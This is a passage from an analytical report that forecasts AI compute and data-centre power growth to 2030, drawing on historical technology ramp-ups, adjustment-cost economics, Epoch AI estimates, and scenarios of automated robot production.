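The peak figure for power compares the rated power of chips sold in the last quarters of 2022 and 2023. It is slightly too high because the data for Google's chips in 2022 are incomplete.

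### How the 2024 study's assumptions have held up

Epoch AI's 2024 study examined each input separately. It concluded that by 2030 a developer could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Power was likely to be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. Two years later, several of the study's assumptions about supply can be checked.

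| Assumption in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| American data centre capacity grows 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030 | Demand grew 22% in 2025, and one forecast for 2030 is 134 GW |
| AI's part of that grows from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030 | Roughly 22 GW of AI hardware sold to the United States by the end of 2025 |
| Chips' performance per watt improves 1.28x a year | 1.34x to 1.4x |
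| Packaging and memory limit chip output | Correct for 2024 and 2025 |
| New gas or solar power is available three to five years after a decision to build | Optimistic for gas, with turbines on order into 2031 |

The demand figures in the first row come from S&P Global, as reported by Quartz (2026). They start above Epoch AI's 40 GW, so the growth rates are easier to compare than the totals.

The forecast for AI's power was the least accurate. At the assumed growth of 47% a year, AI would have had about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. It had about twice that, even if only 60% of the hardware sold was running. Epoch AI had expected other computing to grow about 8% a year and take up much of the new capacity. Instead, the electricity used by conventional servers grew less than 1% worldwide in 2025. Epoch AI had mentioned that cloud companies might favour AI at the expense of other uses, but left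 this out of its central estimate.

Power has also not been the first constraint so far. Packaging, memory and wafers have each limited chip supply, and Epoch AI's own researchers argued in December 2025 that power was less of an obstacle than most people thought. But the study was about 2030. AI data centres were able to grow quickly when they used a tiny share of the country's electricity, but each further doubling needs twice as many gigawatts as the last. Buyers have already reserved most of the turbines for new gas plants in 2030, while memory makers still have time to add capacity.

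## How to turn past rates into a forecast

To forecast from a past growth rate, a forecaster has to choose which cases to take the rate from, how long it will last and what starting level to apply it to. Researchers who study energy and robots have made these choices differently, and when applied to AI compute, their methods give forecasts for 2030 that differ more than tenfold.

### A distribution of past rates

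An electrolyser uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. In 2021 the world had about 0.6 GW of electrolysers, and plans for ending carbon emissions by 2050 required 6,000 to 8,000 times as much. *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much of that growth was plausible.

"Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply" uses the past growth of wind and solar power to forecast electrolyser capacity. It measures how fast installed wind and solar capacity grew in seven-year periods between 1995 and 2010, and treats the results as a probability distribution. The worldwide mean was 39% a year, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 31% to 47%. Each of 10,000 simulations picked a growth rate at random from this distribution and a starting capacity from another, then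 followed an S-curve towards a ceiling that rose with government targets. The European Union had a 0.2% chance of reaching its target of 100 GW by 2030 in the simulations, even though wind and solar had grown faster there than worldwide.

The team repeated the exercise with eleven exceptionally fast ramp-ups, including American warplanes and cargo ships, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail and smartphones. The mean rate rose to 126% a year, or 2.26x, and the chance of reaching the European target rose to 49%. But only American wartime production grew more than 100% a year, so the mean exceeds the rate of every other case.

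The 126% is also a starting rate, which the team took from the bottom of fitted logistic curves. On such a curve, the average annual multiple between 10% and 90% of the ceiling is the square root of the starting multiple. An industry that started by growing 126% a year, or 2.26x, would average only about 1.5x a year over that range.

### Five years at each rate

These rates describe physical growth. For AI compute, a forecaster also has to include better chips:

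compute after n years = compute now × (physical multiple × chip improvement)^n

The table starts from the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, which need about 30 GW, and assumes chips' work per watt will keep growing 1.34x a year. For the two AI rows, it divides the growth in compute by 1.34 to get the physical growth. The last column compares the power needed with the world's average electricity supply in 2024, which was about 3,500 GW based on Wagenvoort's figure of 31,000 TWh for the year.

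| Rate | Physical growth a year | Compute after five years | Power at the end of 2030 | Share of 2024 world supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar | 1.39x | 22-fold | 160 GW | 4% |
| AI compute since 2024 (2.5x a year) | 1.87x | 98-fold | 680 GW | 19% |
| Eleven fast cases | 2.26x | 255-fold | 1,800 GW | 50% |
| AI compute since 2022 (3.3x a year) | 2.46x | 390-fold | 2,700 GW | 77% |

The last two rows are barely believable. At a growth rate of 2.26x a year, AI data centres would need almost 1,000 GW of new power in 2030 alone. In the best year of the American gas boom, companies added 50–60 GW.

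The wind and solar row is close to a mainstream forecast. According to Tom's Hardware, Gartner expects data centres of all kinds to use more than 1,200 TWh in 2030. In 2025, data centres used about half the electricity they would have used running at peak capacity all year. At that ratio, the row's 160 GW of AI capacity would use around 670 TWh, a little over half of Gartner's total.

The forecast also depends on the starting figure. The 30 GW covers cooling and networking as well as chips, as AIgazine explains. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives just over 10 GW for 15 million H100-equivalents, which is about what the chips alone would draw. Starting from that figure would reduce the gigawatts in every row to about a third.

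### Growth before and after a shock

Denain and Rivière compared how fast production grew before and after a demand shock. The last column divides the growth multiple after the shock by the one before it.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
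| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones, world, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 |

The range of 1.4 to 2.2 for the most comparable cases leaves out the highest and lowest ratios. Leaving out rubber makes sense because the United States was building that industry from almost nothing, and it still took four years. The case for leaving out drones is less obvious. With all six cases, the range would be 1.2 to 4.7, too wide to be much use.

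Applying the method to AI requires a growth rate from before the boom. Power demand at cloud companies' large sites grew about 1.3x a year in the 2010s. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 1.8x to 2.9x a year. AI's physical growth has averaged about 2.5x a year since 2022 and is now about 2x, so the method would have worked well if used when ChatGPT came out.

However, that success depends on the baseline. The electricity use of all the world's data centres had grown only about 1.01x a year. From that baseline, the method would have predicted 1.4x to 2.2x, which is too low for the first years of the boom. A forecaster in 2022 could not have known for sure which baseline was better.

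Today's growth rate of 2x a year already includes the effect of the shock, so applying the multiplier to it would count the shock twice. Multiplying 2x by 1.4 to 2.2 would give 2.8x to 4.4x a year. Even at 2.8x, AI data centres would need about 5,200 GW by the end of 2030, more than the world's electricity supply in 2024.

A second increase of that kind would require both a second shock, perhaps from very high returns on AI, and suppliers that could increase output in response. In past ramp-ups, growth usually slowed after the first surge, as it did in American aircraft production even though the military still wanted more planes.

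### How far and for how long

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012), in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, compared how large technologies became with how long they took to get there. They fitted logistic curves to eight technologies, including oil refineries, nuclear power, jet aircraft, cars and energy-saving light bulbs. For the region where each technology first spread, they found:

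K = 25.74 × e^(0.15 × Δt)

K is an index of the technology's final size relative to the world's energy use at the time, and Δt is the number of years the technology took to grow from 10% to 90% of that size. The formula accounts for 84% of the variation between the eight technologies. Under this formula, a technology that takes ten years longer to spread ends up about 4.5 times as large.

The formula can show when a forecast combines speed and size in an unusual way, but it can't produce a forecast in gigawatts because K is only an index. Wilson and colleagues used the formula to check scenarios for low-carbon power, and found that in most of them technologies grew more slowly than the historical relationship between speed and size implies.

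AI has the opposite problem. Worldwide, Δt ranged from 19 years for nuclear power to 64 years for cars. On a logistic curve, an industry that starts by growing 2x to 2.5x a year has a Δt of only five to six years. If the formula held for a Δt that short, the industry's final size relative to the energy system would be about a seventh or an eighth that of an industry with a Δt of 19 years. By this measure, there is no precedent for AI keeping its present growth rate until it uses a large part of the world's electricity.

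This is weak evidence against such a forecast. It rests on eight data points. Wilson and colleagues also had to leave out technologies that were still growing exponentially, such as solar panels, and those may most resemble AI.

### How well such forecasts have worked

Forecasts that simply extend a trend have a mixed record. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) calculated, as an illustration, that solar power would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027 if its growth continued. In 2024 solar produced 1.9 petawatt-hours (PWh, a thousand TWh), about 2% of the useful energy the world consumes by Wagenvoort's figures. The paper also notes that a forecast for nuclear power made this way in 1980 would have been far too optimistic.

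Fitting an S-curve tends to cause the opposite error, a forecast that is too low. In Wagenvoort's simulations, when an industry was at 5% of its true ceiling, the fitted curve typically put the ceiling at 40% of its true height. The forecasts followed the true path until the industry reached about 20% of its ceiling, then fell below it. A more common fitting method gave a better typical estimate, 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times as high.

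Wagenvoort then backtested a better method on real data from 120 technologies whose later history was known. The method assumes that all technologies follow an S-curve of the same slightly lopsided shape, and combines this assumption with the data available on the date of the forecast.

| Share of the ceiling reached at the time of the forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 5% | a factor of 2.5 |
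| 10% | a factor of 2.1 |
| 25% | a factor of 1.8 |
| 50% | a factor of 1.4 |

These factors are converted from the logarithmic errors in the thesis. They are respectable for forecasts that sometimes extended decades ahead, but they may overstate the method's accuracy, because Wagenvoort chose the curve's shape using the full histories of the same technologies and included only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. The forecast ranges were also too narrow at the top, so Wagenvoort had to widen them.

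While an industry is still growing almost exponentially, the method gives only a very rough estimate of where growth will end. For solar power in 2050, its 90% range is 13 to 470 PWh a year. AI compute is also growing almost exponentially, so a ceiling fitted to its sales figures would be of little use.

Forecasts can be far off even when they are based on similar past cases. *Growth projections of hydrogen electrolysis worldwide with evidence from historical analogs* (Zielonka, Greene and colleagues) used the histories of other technologies to "predict" the past growth of solar and wind power in dozens of countries. The average error was 76% when those technologies were chosen by who buys them, 78% when chosen by how many components they have, and 74% when chosen by how much material they use per dollar of cost. An error of 75% means forecasting 25 or 175 when the true figure is 100.

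No kind of similarity was clearly better than the others. The type of growth curve also made little difference to the average error, except that the most flexible curve did worse, at 91%. The logistic curve gave the narrowest forecast ranges, but its uncertainty estimates were the least accurate. For electrolysers, Zielonka and colleagues found that the forecast depended heavily on which past cases they chose and which planned projects they counted.

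Planned projects turned out to be a poor guide. Odenweller and Ueckerdt, in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, compared companies' announcements with what they built:

| Year | Total capacity announced | Total capacity in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.8 GW | 0.62 GW |
| 2023 | 7.1 GW | 0.92 GW |

These totals include older plants, which makes the record look better than it was. As of 2021, companies had announced 4.3 GW of new capacity for 2023, but they completed only 0.3 GW of it that year, or 7%. No project without a final investment decision opened on time. Even among projects that had one or were already under construction in 2022, only 8% opened on time.

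Because of the shortfall, the 2022 forecast by Odenweller and colleagues also proved too high. They assumed that the world would have at least 1.02 GW in 2023, because projects totaling that much were already running or under construction, and their average estimate was 3.49 GW. The actual figure was 0.92 GW, below their minimum. At 39% growth a year, starting from 0.92 GW instead of 3.49 GW delays every later milestone by about four years.

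Companies should complete a larger share of announced AI data centres than of announced electrolysers, because few customers were willing to pay electrolyser developers' prices, whereas AI chip suppliers are sold out. Even so, Rystad Energy's *The $750 billion buildout* (2026) forecasts that companies will build less than half of the data centre capacity they have announced.

### Errors that make forecasts too high

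One common error is to collect cases because they were fast and then treat their average as normal. In H2-international (2023), Odenweller's team openly described its eleven cases as an "extremely heterogeneous dataset" of technologies with the highest historical growth rates. The team reasonably asked what would happen if electrolysers grew that fast. But the resulting 49% is the chance of reaching the European target if growth is exceptional, and doesn't measure how likely exceptional growth is.

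Mixing stocks with flows is easier to miss. Nine of the eleven cases are stocks, while French nuclear power and American shale gas are yearly flows. Stocks and flows can grow at different rates. American factories made 45 times as many military planes in 1944 as in 1939, or growth of 2.1x a year, but the total number made since the start of 1939 grew 120-fold over the same period, or 2.6x a year. Applying the growth rate of the total to annual production would overestimate it almost threefold after five years.

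Forecasters can overestimate growth when they apply rates from small industries to large ones. The 39% rate for wind and solar comes from a period when both were small. Wagenvoort puts their more recent growth at roughly 30% a year for solar and 20% for wind. Similarly, OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, but the whole industry cannot grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, as one company can.

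### A forecast with a falling growth rate

A constant growth rate is a poor assumption for AI, since growth has already slowed since 2023. A forecaster could instead start from the present rate and let it fall towards the one for wind and solar. Suppose physical growth is 2x in 2026 and falls in equal steps to 1.4x in 2030:

2.0 × 1.85 × 1.7 × 1.55 × 1.4 ≈ 13.6

AI data centres would then need about 410 GW at the end of 2030, or 12% of the world's 2024 electricity supply. With better chips, compute would grow about 59-fold, to roughly 1.2 billion H100-equivalents.

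The error in Wagenvoort's backtest gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If AI is still at an early stage and the median error is a factor of 2.5, compute could easily grow between 24-fold and 150-fold, and about half of outcomes would fall outside that range.

The forecast also has to be physically possible. Under this forecast, AI would need about 117 GW of new power in 2030 alone, almost four times the turbine output GE Vernova plans for that year. Anyone who uses it should be able to say what would supply the rest.

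## Whether high returns can break the pattern

A forecast that AI's growth will slow towards that of wind and solar power assumes that AI will behave like other industries. The usual objection is that AI could be far more profitable than aircraft, solar panels or fibre, and that enough money makes an industry grow faster. This could mean that high returns can raise the growth rate for a few years, sustain a fast rate for a decade, or remove the limit on growth altogether. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often use evidence for the first to support the other two.

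### What high returns can buy

Expanding capacity quickly costs more than expanding it slowly, because companies have to pay for overtime, rush orders and mistakes by untrained staff. Economists call the difference an adjustment cost. In the standard version, it rises with the square of the growth rate, so growing 40% in a year costs four times as much extra as growing 20%. A company keeps investing until one more unit of capital, including the cost of haste, costs as much as it is worth. This gives:

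investment / capital = retirement rate + (q − 1) / φ

Here q is the value of an extra unit of capital divided by its price, and φ (phi) measures how much it costs to expand quickly. When q is 1, the company only replaces what wears out. When q is above 1, its capital grows at a rate of (q − 1)/φ a year.

In the invented example below, 10% of an industry's capital retires each year. Expanding quickly is fairly cheap when φ is 2 and expensive when φ is 8.

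| q | Investment as a share of capital, φ = 2 | Growth, φ = 2 | Growth, φ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1x | 1x |
| 2 | 60% | 1.5x | 1.13x |
| 3 | 110% | 2x | 1.25x |
| 5 | 210% | 3x | 1.5x |

Higher returns always raise growth in this formula, but where expanding quickly is expensive, capital has to be worth five times its price to produce growth of 1.5x. Sustaining that growth is even harder, because q normally falls as an industry expands and customers have already met their most valuable needs. For capital to double every year with φ at 2, q has to stay at 3 while the industry becomes 1,000 times larger over ten years.

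High returns can also raise prices instead of output. Suppose a data centre company values computing equipment at three times its price and would therefore double its capacity in a year. If chipmakers are sold out and charge 2.5 times as much, q (the ratio of value to price) falls from 3 to 1.2, and the company's capacity grows by only 10%. The chipmakers earn the extra return. They will build new factories, and so raise output later, only if they expect high prices to last for years after the factories open. Foundries have been cautious about assuming this.

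Something like this happened in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion that year and still couldn't buy enough compute to meet demand. An analysis in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the supply of tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, was growing 3–4x a year, while demand seemed to be growing about 10x.

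Some of the money went to renting existing compute from other users. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. That was more than Anthropic had spent on all its compute in 2025. The deal gave Anthropic about 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 alone but did not increase the world's total compute.

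### A faster rate for a few years

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that growth in AI companies' compute would soon slow, however promising the returns looked. Investors can't be sure how profitable much larger AI systems will be, so they will pay for a tenfold expansion and see the results before deciding on the next one. The wait also gets longer for bigger projects, because they need things that take longer to build.

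| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

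Between the top and bottom rows, investment rises 10,000-fold and lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI is not certain of this figure. It also mentions eight months in the same article and considers four months plausible.

Epoch AI applied the argument to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to push this to around 2035. The increase is a little less than two tenfold steps. If each step added a year of lead time, but OpenAI could order each expansion before finishing the last, the total delay would be less than two years. The five-year delay therefore depends heavily on investors refusing to commit early, which would make the waits add up.

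They have not refused so far. Epoch AI used OpenAI's own figures for power to estimate its compute:

| End of year | OpenAI's data centre power | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | about 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | about 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | about 1.7 million |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Both companies' spending therefore grew faster than 2.2x a year, the rate from which Epoch AI had expected growth to slow.

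Investors probably learned enough from existing models' revenue to invest without waiting. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Investors could see such figures while the next data centre was still under construction.

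Lead times could still cause a slowdown, later than predicted and for the whole industry at once. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, so they still had room to grow faster than the industry. Epoch AI calculates that most of that room would be gone within five years if they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled. The industry already spends far more than $300 billion a year, the level at which Epoch AI expected new chip factories to become necessary. Wafers became scarce in 2026, before several of TSMC's new fabs were ready.

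There is good evidence that high returns can raise growth for a few years. The power needed by newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2022, compared with about 1.3x for cloud companies' large sites in the 2010s. But some of that growth used up spare capacity and supplies taken from other buyers, and AI companies can't use either twice.

### What a state could add

A government might value AI more than any investor, particularly if it feared that a rival would build it first. In July 2025 Epoch AI examined what the United States could achieve with an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Annual spending peaked at 0.4% of American GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for Apollo. The same shares of GDP today would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

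The study assumed that the government would both spend money and pool private companies' AI chips. The project would have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and need 7.4 GW of power. That would be enough for a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, about two years ahead of the existing trend.

Around half of that gain would come from pooling the country's chips under one organisation. Pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, but only once, and a leading AI company gains roughly that much in a year anyway.

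The money would add less than it seems to, because the study's spending was in line with a simple extrapolation of Nvidia's sales to American companies. Private investment has since far exceeded that spending. The five largest buyers of AI hardware are on course to spend over $800 billion in 2026, more than three times the Apollo figure.

The government's main advantage would be its legal powers. The Defense Production Act lets it put its own orders first, so it could claim turbines and electricity that others were waiting for. Developers already planned to open 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, more than the project needed. The government could speed up its own project considerably, but mostly by redirecting supplies from other buyers, so the effect on the world's total compute would be much smaller.

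Epoch AI's estimate leaves out the effect of such large orders on chip prices. Developers also need time for smaller test runs before a very large one, and more money would not necessarily shorten that time. The most likely reason for such a project might be a war over Taiwan, which would threaten the supply of chips.

### A fast rate for a decade

*Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, an essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), is the best-known forecast that high returns will keep AI compute growing. The compute used to train the largest models had grown about tenfold every two years, and Aschenbrenner extrapolated that trend to estimate the size of the largest training clusters, the groups of chips that train a single model.

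| Year | Power | H100-equivalents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 GW | 1 million | tens of billions of dollars |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 10 million | hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 GW | 100 million | over $1 trillion |

The forecast for 2026 was accurate. In August, Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, and had cost $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first at 1,037 megawatts. Another Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 higher, at 1,246 megawatts. However, Colossus 2 serves three companies, so it is not the single-model training cluster Aschenbrenner meant.

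Aschenbrenner's forecast of ten million H100-equivalents for 2028 looks too high. Epoch AI projected that the largest site in January 2028, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, would have 3.7 million. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, should reach 4.2 million and 2 GW by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Developers may announce larger plans, but they have little time left to build them. Aschenbrenner's power figure is also too high for the number of chips, because he assumed a constant 1 kW per H100-equivalent. At Shackelford's efficiency, ten million would need less than 5 GW.

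For the largest cluster to reach 100 GW in 2030, its power would have to grow 3.2x a year for four years, faster than American aircraft production grew on average during the Second World War. Epoch AI calculated that the largest system would reach 9 GW in 2030 if the trend from 2019 to 2025 continued. Power at the largest site has grown faster since mid-2024, doubling every ten months, but at that rate it would still reach only about 30 GW by the end of 2030.

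Aschenbrenner did not expect a shortage of money. White-collar workers worldwide earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so AI that did even a fraction of their work could earn enough to pay for a trillion-dollar cluster. He also noted that British railway investment in the 1840s totaled about 40% of a year's GDP. If anything, his investment forecast was too low. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, while Epoch AI expected it to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion.

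His case that industry could supply the power is weaker. He calculated that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new gas wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year. The shale boom supports that part. He acknowledged that turbines would be harder, but he thought developers could build enough power plants in about two years for about $100 billion. Combined-cycle plants supplying 100 GW would need about 67 GW of gas turbines, more than twice what GE Vernova plans to make for the whole world in 2030, and the queue for turbines already extends beyond that year.

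Money could become a constraint too. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading AI companies can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, growing their compute 4x a year would require total AI spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, or about 15% of the world's present output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

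### The model in which vast investment pays

*GATE*, an economic model that Epoch AI published in March 2025, includes that possibility. In the model, more compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's work, which raises output and pays for more compute. The model then calculates the investment that is best for long-run consumption, as if a single well-meaning planner controlled the economy.

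In the model described in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the amount worth investing in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The figure is so large because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, which makes automating their work sooner very valuable in the model.

*GATE* does include a penalty for haste. Its equation for the cost of new compute can be rewritten as:

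cost relative to slow expansion = ((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x)

In this equation, x is the new compute bought in a year divided by the existing stock, a sets how large x can get before buying becomes expensive, and χ (chi) sets how steeply the cost then rises. *GATE* uses values of χ above 2, so costs rise more steeply than in the quadratic formula. With illustrative values of 1 for a and 3 for χ, adding as much compute in a year as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price per unit, and adding four times the existing stock costs 10.3 times the normal price.

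The planner in *GATE* can therefore get any growth rate by paying enough, and the compute arrives as soon as the planner pays. A real company that offered ten times the usual price for a new chip factory would still wait years for it. In its article on lead times, Epoch AI called the $25 trillion result dubious and noted that models like *GATE* do not explicitly include such waits.

Potlogea and Ho, who work on the model, also have doubts about it. It predicted 23% growth in the world economy in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely. They tried changing the model so that investors were uncertain how much work AI could automate and developers captured only part of the benefits of their research. Together these changes reduced the best investment to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending. They suggest other possible explanations for the gap, including future regulation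 and taxes, the cost of automating physical work, and errors in the model that investors can see. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

*GATE* is therefore better evidence about what compute might be worth than about how fast anyone could build it. It suggests that q in the adjustment-cost formula could stay high for a long time, though past booms give little reason to expect this. Telecom companies and gas plant developers also believed that demand would justify their spending, and many went bankrupt. Even if q stays high, the growth rate still depends on φ, and the long queues for turbines and chips suggest that building faster is expensive.

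Solar manufacturing had the longest fast ramp-up of the industries compared here, growing 1.38x a year for twenty years. Fast growth can therefore last for decades, though solar's growth was well below AI's current rate.

### Robots that build robots

Removing the limit would require a change in how factories and power plants get built, and AI might provide it by doing the work itself. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought describe as a rough research note, argues that once robots can do every job involved in making robots, they can build more and more of them, and the number of human workers no longer limits production.

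They expect AI to raise output even before that, by directing human workers. An AI system could watch a worker through a phone camera and give advice, or replan a whole factory. They estimate this could increase physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run companies, and about twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. That is far more than the historical evidence suggests. In American aircraft plants during the war, a doubling of demand raised productivity by only about 26%. Faster workers also do little to relieve a shortage of machines or permits.

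For fully automated factories, Forethought estimates a first doubling time in two ways:

- **From factories.** American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines, so factories that made only more factories could double in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less.
- **From robots.** A $100,000 robot that worked day and night could do work worth about $240,000 a year, paying for itself in five months. But doubling that fast would mean building new factories in weeks, at very high cost. Allowing for this gives one to two years, and cheaper design and management might bring it back to about one.

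Factory costs matter because companies normally spread them over many years of production. If a factory has to pay for itself in one year instead of ten, each robot has to cover ten times as much of the factory's cost. The note's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, while its appendix gives a few years as more likely. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

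Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. They also mention a serious objection, that one kind of machine or building might improve much more slowly than the rest and limit overall growth. ASML's lithography machines are an obvious candidate.

Binder's AI Frontiers article *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) reached a similar estimate from better data. Binder used the American government's 2017 input-output tables, which show what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He added the cost of the robots and chips needed to replace workers, then calculated the fastest rate at which the system could reproduce itself. At that rate, output would double about once a year, or in somewhat under two years with construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

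This result depends on AI that can do all the mental and physical work people do, at a competitive cost. Binder does not claim that such AI exists or that anyone knows when it will. He assumes no other new technology, and he argues that more efficient production methods would make growth faster than his estimate.

He also answers several objections. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because those freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining one. (This is the same arithmetic as for redirection, and it works only if the freed workers can learn the remaining jobs.) Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so costlier minerals would not slow growth much. Regulation could slow growth, but a country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them.

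A harder problem is that input-output tables record purchases mostly in money. They can show how much machinery the chip industry buys, but not that only one company makes an essential machine, or how long that company needs to train its suppliers. The economist Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, used it in 1945 to predict American steel requirements for 1950 to within a few percentage points. The accuracy of his prediction is impressive evidence that the tables capture what industries need from one another, but nobody has been able to test them on an economy that doubles every year.

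Even Binder's scenario starts slowly. It assumes that suitable AI arrives today, when there are few robots and not enough machine tools to make more. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, growing 1.19x a year, and then two more years to double again. The power needed by newly sold AI chips is already growing about 2x a year, so during those first four years AI data centres would still have to take electricity from other users to keep growing at their present pace.

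Automated construction therefore matters for a forecast to 2030 only if it arrives very soon. If it does, lead times for the slowest inputs should start to fall. In 2026 there was no sign of this for chip factories or large gas turbines.
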